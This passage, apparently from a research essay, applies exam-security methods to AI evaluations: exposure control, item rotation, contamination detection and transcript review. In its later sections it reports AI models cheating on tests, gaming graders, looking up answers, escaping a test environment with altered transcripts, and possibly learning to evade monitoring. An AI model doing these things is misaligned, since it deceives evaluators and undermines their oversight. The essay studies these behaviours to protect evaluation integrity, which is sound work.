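Withholding one item makes the computer select others more often. If the second-best item originally came up for 15% of candidates, it could now come up for as many as 55%, because the computer withholds the best item from 40%. The second item would then need a limit too. The board therefore has to find all the limits by simulation, which Gu sets out in five steps:

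1. Give every item a control value, K, of 1, so that the computer always gives an item it selects.
2. Simulate the test on a large sample of candidates with the expected spread of ability. Whenever the computer selects an item, draw a random number between 0 and 1, and give the item only if the number is no higher than K.
3. Record the share of candidates for whom the computer selected each item, P(S).
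4. If P(S) is above the cap, set the item's K to the cap divided by P(S). Otherwise set it to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new values until the highest exposure rate settles just above the cap.

The cap limits an item's average exposure across all candidates, which can hide heavy use in one group. If the computer selects a hard item only for the top fifth of candidates, every one of them can see it and its exposure will still be within a 20% cap. The board can set a separate K for each level of ability, but when Han simulated this, scores became much less precise for the weakest and strongest candidates, because the pool had too few very easy and very hard items. The Sympson-Hetter method also can't bring rarely selected items into use, since the computer never gives an item it doesn't select. The board has to repeat the simulations whenever it changes even one item.

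Van der Linden and Veldkamp avoid the simulations by counting how often each item is used. Before each candidate starts, the computer randomly selects which items are available, and an item that has appeared too often is less likely to be selected. With items from the Law School Admission Test, this kept exposure rates on target with a negligible effect on accuracy.

### Saving good questions and rotating pools

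Another way to even out exposure is to save the most discriminating items for late in the test, when the computer's estimate of the candidate's ability is more accurate. Used early, these items can give less information than less discriminating ones. For example, if the early estimate is two units too low, the computer picks an item two units too easy. An item with a discrimination of 2 then gives only 0.07 units of information, while one with a discrimination of 1 gives 0.10.

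Chang and Ying describe their method for doing this, a-stratified selection (named after the parameter *a*), in *Nonlinear Sequential Designs for Logistic Item Response Theory Models* (2009). In an example from Han, the board sorts 90 items by discrimination into three groups of 30. A nine-question test takes its first three questions from the least discriminating items, the next three from the middle group and the last three from the most discriminating. Within each group, the computer picks the item whose difficulty is closest to its current estimate of the candidate's ability. In Han's simulation of this method, no item's exposure rate went above 20%, even without a cap on exposure.

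Discriminating items also tend to be hard, so the last group may have few suitable questions for weak candidates. Boards can correct this by sorting the items by difficulty and then dividing the items at each level among the groups.

Boards can also rotate pools of questions. In *Constructing rotating item pools for constrained adaptive testing*, Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2004) divide a master pool into smaller ones with similar content and statistical properties, which the board uses in turn. This can rest popular questions and bring rarely used ones into use.

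Rotation helps against theft only if the pool changes between the theft and the exam. Suppose five thieves each take the test and see 30 random questions. If the questions come from a single pool of 300, the thieves together see about 41% of it. If the board splits the 300 into three pools of 100, and all five thieves take the test while the same pool is in use, they see about 83% of that pool. Their customers then do better than they would with a single pool if they take the test while that pool is in use, but gain nothing once the board switches pools. *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools* (Zhang and Chang, 2005) works out the conditions under which several pools are safer than one.

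Yi, Zhang and Chang (2006), in *Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, found that organized theft could do very severe damage, especially early in an item pool's use. Of the three item-selection methods they compared, the most vulnerable was choosing the most informative item under a Sympson-Hetter cap, which limits how often each item is shown. Such limits are therefore poor protection against candidates who combine what they saw.

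### How much two tests have in common

Boards also measure overlap, the average share of questions that two candidates' tests have in common. Kaplan claimed that anyone who took the early computer GRE twice within six months would know half the questions the second time. ETS replied that its pools were too large for memorizing to help. But Cole later said that one of her two main concerns was the high overlap among the tests Kaplan's employees took.

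Overlap depends directly on exposure rates, as Chen, Ankenmann and Spray (1999) show in *Exploring the Relationship Between Item Exposure Rate and Test Overlap Rate*. An item with exposure rate *r* appears in both of two randomly chosen tests with probability r². Adding this up over the pool gives the expected number of shared items, and dividing by the length of the test gives the overlap. For a pool of *N* items, tests of *n* items, and exposure rates with variance *V*, the result for a large number of candidates is

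mean overlap = (N/n)V + n/N.

The second term, *n*/*N*, is the average exposure rate and also the lowest overlap the board can achieve, which it reaches when every item appears equally often. With 300 items and 30-question tests, the minimum is 10%. If the variance is 0.02, overlap rises to 10 × 0.02 + 0.1, or 30%. That would happen, for example, if a fifth of the items each appeared in about 38% of tests and the rest each appeared in about 3%.

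The formula also explains why adding more questions can reduce overlap so little. In one set of simulations that Chen, Ankenmann and Spray report, doubling the pool from 360 items to 720 without exposure control reduced overlap only from 37% to 34%, because the computer still chose a small number of items most often. In another set, with 20-question tests and 360 items, a 20% exposure cap reduced overlap from 26% to just under 10% and the share of the pool that never appeared from 63% to 22%.

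### Keeping scores comparable

If candidates answer different questions, the board has to make sure that equal scores represent equal ability. Wang (2022) notes in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions* that this also applies to rotated pools. Boards can adjust the scores on different forms of an exam to make them comparable, which is called equating. One common method is to include some of the same questions, called anchor items, in both forms.

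Suppose spring candidates average 70% on their form and autumn candidates average 66% on theirs, while both groups average 60% on the anchor items. The groups seem equally able, so the autumn form must be about 4 points harder, and the board adds 4 points to each autumn score.

Now suppose the anchor items leak over the summer and the autumn candidates average 66% on them. The board wrongly concludes that these candidates are 6 points better than the spring group and that their form is 10 points harder, so it adds 10 points. Every autumn candidate gets 6 undeserved points, including those who never saw a leaked question. (This assumes that a point on the anchor items is worth a point on the whole test.)

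Anchor items are also the most exposed, because everyone who takes either form sees them. In an adaptive test, the items' recorded difficulties serve much the same purpose as an anchor. A leaked item becomes easier than its recorded difficulty for anyone who has seen it, so the computer overestimates their ability.

### Twenty checkpoints from one lab

AI researchers already use item response theory, mainly to make testing cheaper and more reliable. *Survey of Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Zhuang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that picked 100 informative questions from the 14,000 in MMLU and used them to estimate language models' performance accurately. If evaluators give every model the same 100 questions, each question has an exposure rate of 100%, which is nearly the opposite of exposure control. The survey lists exposure control among the requirements for adaptive tests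 of both people and AI. But there seems to be little direct evidence of how it would work against a developer that trains on the questions it sees, so the argument rests mostly on arithmetic.

Suppose an evaluator has 300 honesty scenarios and gives a random 30 of them to each of 20 checkpoints from one lab, and the lab keeps the logs. Each scenario appears in about 10% of the tests, and two tests share about 10% of their scenarios on average, the minimum for a pool of this size. An exam board would be happy with these figures. But the chance that a given scenario appears in none of the 20 tests is only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the lab will have logged about 88% of the pool, or 264 scenarios. If the evaluator tests another checkpoint, the lab will already have about 26 of the 30 scenarios.

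Kaplan also needed about 20 test-takers to collect most of the GRE's questions, but it had to organize those people and rely on their memories. A lab gets an exact copy of every prompt just by having its models tested. Exam boards can usually assume that most candidates won't share what they saw, but an evaluator has to assume that a lab will combine the prompts from all its checkpoints. The evaluator therefore needs to measure how much of the question pool a lab has seen in total, rather than the overlap between two tests at a time.

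There are also far fewer models than human candidates. Estimating an item's difficulty and discrimination usually takes hundreds of responses, according to *BanditCAT and AutoIRT* (Sharpnack, Hao and colleagues, 2024), which describes a method that needs fewer, developed for Duolingo's English test. Han warns that a program with fewer than 100 candidates a year may never build a usable pool. An evaluator could collect more responses from models with downloadable weights, but many of these are closely related, and items that separate them may not separate the leading models. The Sympson-Hetter simulations also need a fairly stable population of candidates, but new models keep changing the range of ability. The strongest models would tend to get the same hard items, like the top fifth of candidates in the earlier example.

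The biggest difference is that a model's training can carry over to questions it hasn't seen. Someone who memorizes a GRE question mostly gains on that question, but a lab that trains on 264 scenarios may also raise its model's score on the other 36, whether or not the model becomes more honest, because all 300 share a format and a judge. Even if the scenarios rotate, the same judge scores every test, so its exposure rate is 100%. Exposure control can limit contamination, but it does much less about coaching, partly because a lab can practice a type of task without leaked items. The older models, for example, gained 9 points on MMLU from training on other tests' questions.

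Equating should be easier for models than for people. A finished model's weights don't change when it takes a test, so an evaluator can give the old and new forms to the same models and compare the scores without anchor items. If the evaluator runs downloadable models on its own computers, no developer sees the new questions. The models would need to vary enough in honesty for their scores to show whether one form was harder, and some should be close to the leading models.

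### What an AI evaluator could still use

An evaluator could cap how many different items each developer sees, instead of capping each item's exposure rate. Counting actual use, as van der Linden and Veldkamp do, would suit this well if the evaluator kept a separate count for each developer.

Unlike an exam board, an evaluator should want high overlap between the tests it gives one lab. It could give the first 19 checkpoints the same 30 scenarios and save 30 that the lab has not seen for the version the lab plans to release. The lab would then see 60 scenarios, or 20% of the pool, instead of 264. The first 30 would gradually stop being an independent measure of honesty, but a sudden fall in the score on them would still be worth investigating.

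But thirty scenarios are too few for a precise final score. If a model is honest in 80% of scenarios, a 30-scenario test has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Using 100 new scenarios would reduce this to about 8 points, but the lab would then have seen 130 scenarios, or 43% of the pool. The evaluator could give the same final scenarios to several labs at about the same time, provided the labs don't share their logs.

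Retirement rules would have to be stricter for AI evaluations than for human exams. A board can stop using a question for a while and then bring it back for new candidates, most of whom will never have heard of it. A lab can keep its logs indefinitely, so the evaluator should never again count a scenario as unseen for a lab that has seen it. Giving each of the 20 checkpoints 30 new scenarios would use up 600. These would cost between $120,000 and $1.2 million for one lab, at the $200 to $2,000 per task that Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly quoted. The 60 scenarios in the cheaper plan would cost between $12,000 and $120,000. Retired scenarios could still be used, for example, as practice material or for comparison with unseen ones when checking for leaks.

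A larger pool helps if the evaluator chooses from it at random. The table assumes 20 tests of 30 scenarios each, all from the same lab.

| Scenarios in the pool | Average overlap between two tests | Scenarios the lab has seen | Share of the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 10% | 264 | 88% |
| 600 | 5% | 385 | 64% |
| 3,000 | 1% | 546 | 18% |

With 3,000 scenarios, the lab collects more in total, but about 25 of the 30 in its next test will be new. Choosing items at random needn't make scores much less accurate. Su and colleagues had the computer choose at random while favoring informative items, which brought all or nearly all of each pool into use. Accuracy fell slightly on short tests and hardly at all on longer ones. Most of their tests were questionnaires on subjects such as personality, attitudes and work preferences. These are closer to behavioral evaluations than a mathematics exam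 is, though the people filling them in had much less reason to prepare.

The cheapest way to enlarge a question pool is to generate variants of existing questions. Sharpnack and colleagues call this item cloning and list it among the methods of exposure control. For the charity scenario, a program could change the organization, the figures and the person asking for the letter. The lab's model could then no longer pass by memorizing "61 of 200", but it could still learn the template the variants share.

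The evaluator should therefore count the templates a lab has seen as well as the scenarios. Suppose the 300 scenarios are 20 variants of each of 15 templates. A test of 30 random scenarios would include about 13 of the templates, so the lab would see most of them in its first test instead of its twentieth. Keeping back five whole templates for the final test, preferably with a different judge, would protect it better than keeping back a third of the variants of every template.

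## How can a compromised test be detected?

Limits on exposure sometimes fail, so a test's owner needs a way to detect when the test has been compromised. A test is compromised when its takers have seen the questions, or practiced on very similar ones, and their scores no longer support the usual conclusion as a result. Exam boards have checked their results for signs of this for decades, and some of their methods also work on models.

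### Odd answers and fast ones

Person-fit statistics measure how well a candidate's right and wrong answers match the difficulty of the questions. Suppose two questions each have a discrimination of 1, and one is two units below a candidate's ability while the other is two units above it. By the formula in the previous section, the candidate has an 88% chance of getting the easy one right and a 12% chance of getting the hard one right. Getting only the easy one right is about 55 times as likely as getting only the hard one right. One reversal is weak evidence, because people misread questions and make lucky guesses. A person-fit statistic combines the evidence from the whole test, and the board investigates candidates whose patterns are extremely unlikely.

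This check misses a candidate who has memorized every answer, because a very able candidate would also get a perfect score. Boards can also look at response times. In *Bayesian Procedures for Identifying Aberrant Response-Time Patterns in Adaptive Testing*, Wim van der Linden and Fanmin Guo (2008) modeled the logarithm of the response time as a normal distribution whose average depends on how much work the question takes and how fast the candidate generally works. Suppose a question usually takes 90 seconds, and a candidate has needed 20% less time than average on the others. The expected time is then 72 seconds. If the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.4, an answer after 15 seconds is about four standard deviations too fast. If that answer is also correct, the candidate may have known it beforehand.

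GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench tasks that OpenAI's reviewers considered almost impossible. A person-fit statistic picks out this kind of result. On an honesty suite, it might pick out a model that lies under mild pressure but never in a harsher, well-known scenario. But questions that are hard for people can be easy for models, so an evaluator would have to estimate difficulty from other models' results. Response time is less useful because it depends on the hardware. Evaluators could use the length of the model's reasoning instead, though some models write little on any question.

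### Questions that suddenly become easier

Because leaks make questions easier, boards also monitor each question over time. A rise in the share of candidates who get a question right is weak evidence of a leak, because the share also rises when a stronger group takes the test. *Item Quality Control in Educational Testing* (Chen, Lee and Li, 2020) first estimates the group's ability from questions known to be uncompromised, such as ones the board has never used before. It then uses that estimate to predict the share of candidates who will get the monitored question right. The monitoring statistic is the difference between the actual and predicted shares, divided by its standard error.

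Suppose the prediction for 1,000 candidates is 60%, but a tenth of them have learned the answer. If those candidates all get the question right, the expected share rises to 60% + 10% × 40%, or 64%. With a standard error of about 1.5 points, the statistic should be about 2.6 instead of zero. One result like this could be chance, so the method updates the probability of a leak each time the board uses the question:

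new U = (1 + old U) × L / (1 − ρ)

probability of a leak = U / (U + 1/ρ).

Here ρ is the chance that any one use of the question leads to a leak. *L* is how many times more likely the result is if the question has leaked than if it hasn't, and *U* starts at zero. If ρ is 1% and exactly 64% of the answers are correct, *L* is about 28 and the probability of a leak is about 22%. A second identical result raises the probability to about 89%.

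The board then has to decide which questions to investigate. Older methods evaluate each question separately. CUSUM, for example, adds up a question's deviations over time and flags the question when the total crosses a limit. This can find leaked questions, but it doesn't show how many remain among those it didn't flag. Chen and colleagues control the risk of missed leaks across the whole pool. Their method sorts the questions from least to most suspicious and keeps as many as it can while the average probability of a leak among those kept stays below a set level, such as 1%.

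For example, five questions might have probabilities of being compromised of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1%, 2% and 30%. The first four average 0.9%, so the board keeps them, including the one at 2%, and investigates only the fifth. No rule with the same guarantee can flag fewer questions at that point. If the board doesn't know the leak rate or how many candidates have seen a leaked question, it can assume the worst plausible values. The guarantee still holds, but the board will probably have to review more sound questions.

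An AI evaluator rarely has 1,000 candidates at a sitting. Each new model is more like one candidate, and running it many times measures it more precisely but doesn't add more candidates. With so few models, the evaluator can learn little about any single scenario and has to look for a difference across many scenarios.

### Comparing old scenarios with new ones

Suppose a model is honest in 80% of 300 old scenarios and 72% of 300 new ones. The standard error of the difference is

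√(0.80 × 0.20/300 + 0.72 × 0.28/300) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points, so the 8-point gap is about 2.3 standard errors. If the two sets are equally hard, a model that had never seen either would show a gap this wide, in one direction or the other, about 2% of the time. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points. And an evaluator who makes the same comparison for 20 untainted models has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm.

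The comparison also depends heavily on the two sets being equally hard. If the new set is 3 points harder, only 5 points of the gap remain, or 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. To check this, the evaluator can give both sets to models that can't have trained on the old scenarios, such as models released before anyone wrote them. The evaluator can also mix the new scenarios in with the old, as Koretz and Béguin proposed doing with audit items in school tests, so that the model is less likely to treat the two sets differently.

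This method only requires the ability to run the model, but the new scenarios are expensive. At Barber and Denain's usual prices, 300 would cost between $60,000 and $600,000. It is cheaper to alter the old scenarios. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) advises evaluators to choose the alterations before scoring and to change only details that shouldn't matter, such as names and numbers. The evaluator then reports the scores on the original and altered scenarios, with their margins of error. The paper treats a gap too large for chance as evidence of contamination, but not proof.

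### Traces of the test's text

Other methods look for signs that a model has memorized the text of a test. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) uses the order of the questions. If the published order is arbitrary, a model that has never seen the file should be no more likely to favor that order than any other. A model that memorized the file may assign the published order a higher probability. The evaluator measures the probability the model assigns to the published order and to, say, 99 random shufflings. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100.

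The order test doesn't require two equally hard sets of questions, as the comparison of scores does, but it needs the probabilities the model assigns to a given text, which many companies don't provide. It also works only if the model trained on the questions in their published order. A lab that uses a suite as a training reward normally shuffles the tasks, and the algorithm rewards the model's answers without teaching it to predict the questions. The test would therefore probably find nothing, even if the lab had used every item hundreds of times.

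A canary string is a long random code that a test's authors put in its files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. If a model can complete the code from its first few characters, it has almost certainly trained on text containing it, because it couldn't guess the rest. A model that can't complete the code may still have seen the questions, because copies of a test often circulate without the code, and training tasks that software makes from the test need not include it.

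Test authors can also hide a mark in the questions. In one design, they write two equally natural versions of each scenario, publish one at random and keep the other secret. For example, a charity's office might be on the second floor in one version and the third in the other. A model that has never seen the suite should assign the published version a higher probability about half the time. With 300 scenarios, the expected count is 150, with a standard deviation of about 9. If the published version is more probable in 180 of them, the result is about 3.5 standard deviations from chance. A statistical watermark works in a similar way, but spreads the mark across many word choices. Detecting either kind of mark requires access to the model's probabilities, and both weaken if a lab rewrites the scenarios.

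### After reinforcement learning

Many contamination detectors assume that a model assigns unusually high probability to text it has trained on. This is reasonable when training teaches the model to reproduce text, but reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers, so there may be no fixed text to remember. *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that existing detectors did little better than chance on test items used in reinforcement learning.

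Tao and colleagues' own detector, Self-Critique, tests whether a model can move away from its first approach to a problem. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow a model's answers to the approaches that earned rewards, especially on problems it trained on. The evaluator has the model solve a problem, then shows it that solution and asks for a different one. For each answer, the evaluator records how uncertain the model was at each word. If the two records are very similar, the model probably couldn't change its approach, and the detector counts this as a sign that it trained on the problem.

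The usual measure of a detector is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen trained item above a randomly chosen untrained one. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, compared with 0.5 for chance. The individual results are noisy because two of the four sets came from a mathematics contest with only 30 problems, half of them used in training. An AUC of 0.72 on such a set is only about two standard errors above chance. The detector also did worse on problems that were probably in the model's earlier training data.

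A detector with an AUC of 0.70 is too weak to show that a lab trained on any particular scenario, but it could provide strong evidence about a whole suite. If it separated 300 old scenarios from 300 new ones with that AUC, the result would be more than eight standard errors above chance. This would be evidence of training only if the detector was responding to training and not to some other difference between the sets. The evaluator needs the model's probabilities for at least its few most likely next words. *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards (2025)* also finds that a model's behavior in response to a prompt is a better sign of training than its fit to a fixed text, but its audits require access to the model's internals.

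Comparing a model's scores on practiced and held-out problems can reveal training that probability-based detectors miss. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) mixed 64 problems from MATH-500 into 640 reinforcement learning prompts and held out another 64. After training, the model solved 17.0% of the practiced problems and 8.8% of the held-out ones, and the gap between the two sets had grown from 0.9 points to 8.2. Probability-based detectors still had little signal to detect. The plausible range for the gap was 1 to 16 points, so the result only just excludes chance.

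Reinforcement learning can also make earlier contamination harder to detect. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested ten detectors on reasoning models. Some could detect test questions used in an earlier stage of training, but they became less reliable after reinforcement learning, even though the scores stayed inflated. Since most leading models go through a lot of reinforcement learning, a negative result from such a detector is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that evaluators report "no contamination detected" only as a finding specific to the method and access they had.

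### Why practice on look-alikes escapes most methods

Suppose four models started with an honesty score of 70%. One had no further training, one memorized the old scenarios, one learned to handle the template those scenarios share, and one became more honest.

| | Old scenarios | New scenarios, same template | A different kind of honesty test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 70% | 70% | 70% |
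| Memorized the scenarios | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Learned the template | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Became more honest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Comparing a model's results on old and new scenarios detects only memorization. A model that learned the test's template will look the same as one that wasn't trained on the test until both take a different kind of test. Methods that search for traces of the test's text have the same limitation, because a lab can teach the template without using any sentences from the original suite.

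In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) trained the model Olmo 3 on look-alikes of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning test. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and by about as much on the other, so comparing the two halves would not have revealed the contamination. Training on exact copies had the same effect. Accuracy on a related set of detective puzzles stayed flat, but the model scored near chance on those, so they may have been too hard to show an improvement.

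The results were different on MBPP, a programming test. Training on exact copies of half the problems raised accuracy by 17 points on that half and 9 on the other, so comparing the halves would have revealed about half the gain. Training on look-alikes raised accuracy by 2 points on the problems they imitated and 7 on the rest, so an evaluator who expected old problems to look suspiciously easy would have seen the opposite. Even an evaluator who could search the training data would miss most look-alikes with the usual tools. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of those that Spiesberger and colleagues confirmed in Olmo 3's data.

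An evaluator could hide a quirk in its grader, which might survive even if a marker in the test's text doesn't. For example, the grader could give slightly higher scores to letters that state the figure in the first sentence. A model trained on those scores could pick up the habit and show it even in scenarios the lab wrote itself. Because plenty of honest letters begin that way, the evaluator would compare the model with the lab's earlier ones. The quirk would make the grader a little less accurate, and it would be useless once the lab knew about it.

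Otherwise, the evaluator needs a test with a different design, as in the 1991 school study. A large gap between the two scores shows that the score on the familiar test is inflated. It doesn't show that the lab trained on the evaluator's suite, because the lab might have practiced on similar scenarios of its own. This distinction matters when accusing the lab of misconduct, but not when deciding how far to trust the score.

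### Reading the transcripts

A model can also obtain an answer, or find a way around the task, while the test is running. Angulo and colleagues point out that this kind of contamination occurs within a particular run, so a benchmark's developers can't rule it out in advance, however well they guard the questions. They recommend that evaluators read the transcripts and report what they find along with the score.

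According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR runs each task six times. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people then review them and decide whether to change the score. This kind of review cut the estimate of GPT-5.4's time horizon from about 13 hours to about 6. A few runs can make a large difference because METR fits a curve to success rates on tasks of different lengths, and it has few very long tasks. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

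The result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended even more on how METR treated cheating. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR (2026) calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
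| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts attempts that involved cheating as failures. This may underestimate the model, which could perhaps have finished some of those tasks honestly. Discarding the attempts avoids assuming the model would have failed, but leaves several of the most informative long tasks with no data. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend.

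Hamin and Edelman describe a wider range of cheating, which NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found by searching its old evaluation logs. They distinguish solution contamination, in which a model finds information that improperly reveals the answer, from grader gaming, in which it satisfies the automatic scorer without doing the intended task. Solution contamination led to success in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 0.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Grader gaming succeeded in at least 0.2% of logs on SWE-bench Verified and 4.8% on an internal version of CVE-Bench, another security test.

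NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes how CAISI used models to review transcripts because there were too many for people to read. Three reviewer models received each transcript with a list of known problems and rated their confidence that the tested model had cheated from 1 to 10. CAISI counted cases with an average rating of at least 5. NIST found the reviewers more reliable when they also had the intended solution, presumably because they could then identify where the tested model had departed from it. People confirmed every successful case of cheating, but nobody checked all the transcripts that the reviewers had passed, so the true rates could be higher. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* adds that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. These attempts aren't visible in a score, though they are evidence of how the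 model behaves.

Evaluators can also change the test so that cheating shows up in the score. NIST's *Background* describes two examples. Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and when it blocked a website that hosted many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon and Anthropic wrote impossible versions of common tasks, so that models could succeed only by cheating, and some leading models cheated on most of them.

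Anthropic reviewed transcripts and reran some questions to correct Claude Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. An improved check flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent version. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaked answers and reran those 11 questions. The model still got 8 right, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered it nearly four times as much. For the single-agent version, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. Rerunning is fairer than marking answers wrong, but it works only if the evaluator has found every leak.

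Transcript review does little to detect whether a model practiced for the test beforehand. A model that has learned the charity template writes an honest letter, and nothing in the transcript distinguishes it from a letter by a model that is honest everywhere. Transcripts are also not always reliable. Angulo and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which models broke out of a test environment, and investigators found that the transcripts had been altered.

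METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly overtly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behavior. METR might become more concerned if later models cheat much less, since those models could have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a normal pre-release test can't determine whether they have, because an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

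## What can private, randomized and renewed tests achieve?

An evaluator that keeps its scenarios private gives a lab nothing specific to train on. Published tests lack this protection because copies of them spread into models' training text. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that when the base model ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base was given one problem from HumanEval, a public programming test, it solved the problem and then wrote out the next ones in their published order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval's problems.

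Keeping tests private might also change what a lab trains for. A lab that doesn't know what an evaluator will test may improve its model more broadly than the evaluator could check.

### A game between evaluator and developer

*Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a game. The evaluator wants a model that does well on every task that matters to society, weighted by importance, but has tests for only some of those tasks. The developer may know about more of these tasks, since labs often have private tests of their own. The evaluator first announces how it will choose and score tasks. The developer then trains the model it expects to score highest, and the evaluator runs the test.

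Suppose a model might lie at work in ten equally important situations, and the evaluator has scenarios for six. If the evaluator publishes those scenarios, a lab that cares only about its score will train for them and ignore the other four situations. Truong and colleagues prove that, for any fixed, published test, whatever the test omits could matter so much that the highest-scoring model isn't the best one. This is a worst-case result. Honesty learned in six situations may well carry over to the other four, in which case publishing does less harm.

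Now suppose the evaluator keeps its scenarios private and scores the model on one it draws at random. The lab knows about all ten situations but not which the evaluator can test. If it considers all ten equally likely to be tested, its best plan is to train for all ten, including the four for which the evaluator has no scenarios.

The loss is the gap in overall performance between the best possible model and the one the developer trains. Under this arrangement, Truong and colleagues prove that

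loss ≤ 4B × TV.

Here B is the most that the choice of model can change the score on any one task. TV, the total variation distance, is the share of probability that would have to move to make the developer's beliefs about what the evaluator will test match the tasks' true importance.

The benefit comes from the lab's uncertainty, not from the random draw itself. If the lab learns that the evaluator has scenarios for only six situations, it will train for those six, as it would if the evaluator had published them. The distance is then 0.4 and the bound is 1.6B. This bound guarantees nothing, because overall performance is an average of task scores and the loss can never exceed B.

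### What a steadier score costs

A score from one random task is too noisy to be much use. If the evaluator averages *k* tasks instead, the variance of the score is about σ²/*k*, where σ² is the variance of the model's scores across the evaluator's tasks. But in the repeated version of the game, the developer sees the tasks after each round and gradually learns what the evaluator tests. After *t* rounds, with *F* possible tasks, the bound becomes

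loss ≤ 4B × kt / (kt + F).

The table assumes 1,000 possible tasks, 20 rounds and a σ of 20 points.

| Tasks per round | Tasks shown in 20 rounds | Bound on the loss | Typical error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 2B | 2.8 points |
| 10 | 200 | 0.67B | 6.3 points |
| 5 | 100 | 0.36B | 8.9 points |

Using 10 tasks a round instead of 50 cuts the bound to a third but makes the variance five times as large. The bound of 2B guarantees nothing, because the maximum loss is B. The formula stops giving a useful bound once the number of tasks the developer has seen exceeds a third of the total, which happens in round 7 with 50 tasks a round and in round 34 with 10. Tightening one loose step in the proof would halve the bound, but with 50 tasks a round it would still allow the maximum loss by round 20.

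The formula makes the strong assumptions that the developer knows every possible task, starts with correct beliefs about which ones matter, and revises those beliefs slowly, because the proof gives them as much weight as *F* observed tasks. If a lab gave its starting beliefs the weight of only 100 observations, seeing 200 tasks would be enough to remove the guarantee.

An evaluator can counter this learning by changing what it tests. User complaints and audits reveal situations that its scenarios don't cover, and as it adds them, the lab's knowledge of the old test goes out of date. The additions have to be new kinds of task, because fresh examples of the old kinds leave the lab's knowledge just as useful as before.

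### Simulated developers

Truong and colleagues tried out the theory in a simulation based on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, without training any language models. They fitted a statistical model to 48 language models' answers to 13,542 questions. The statistical model described each question as a mixture of eight skills, and they used it to build a pool of 400 tasks. They hid four of the skills from the evaluator, so it knew only the 90 tasks that used none of those four. The developer had a fixed budget to divide among all eight skills.

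A developer that knew about all eight skills and had enough sample tasks came close to the best possible overall performance when the evaluator drew tasks privately. Performance stayed lower when the evaluator published its tasks, however many it published. Developers that knew about fewer skills gained less from the private draw.

When the evaluator never corrected the test, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds, and it grew faster with more tasks per round. When the evaluator shifted a tenth or a fifth of the test toward a newly found gap each round, the loss rose at first and then fell. The loss was worst with many tasks per round and little correction, which Truong and colleagues say is the default for many benchmarks. They also note that HELM, a large benchmark suite from Stanford, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, so correction may be slow in practice.

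They also derive a formula for the best number of tasks per round, but it is only a rough guide. In one simulated setting it gave about 10 tasks when the best number was 3, and in another it gave about 12 when the best was 34. In the second setting, a wide range of numbers did nearly as well as the best.

The simulation shows how the theory works when its assumptions hold. The most important assumption is that the developer is well informed. Truong and colleagues point to OpenAI's investment in advanced benchmarks as a sign that labs are well informed. That is plausible for mathematics and programming, but it is less clear that labs know more than outside specialists about deception or sabotage, and a lab can't train for a situation that neither it nor the evaluator has thought of. But labs can narrow down what an evaluator tests by reading its papers.

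In the game, each score also equals the model's true performance on that task. In the terms used for schools, the game covers reallocation, where a lab neglects whatever the test leaves out, but not coaching. A model could score well in all ten situations without being honest in any of them if its lab learned what the judge misses, or if the model recognized tests.

### Answering repeated queries safely

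If the evaluator runs the tests itself and reveals only scores, the lab learns much less than in the game, where it sees the tasks. But scores leak information too, so a lab can inflate its score on a yes-or-no test by combining sets of random answers that happened to score well.

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) propose a simple defense in which the organizer tells a participant a new score only if it beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a 2-point margin, a lab whose best checkpoint scored 71% would see 71% again if its next checkpoint scored 72%, but would see 74% if it scored 74%. Small differences are mostly luck, so the lab loses little useful information by not seeing them. A score can improve by 2 points at most 50 times between 0 and 100, so the lab can't learn much about the hidden answers, however many checkpoints it submits.

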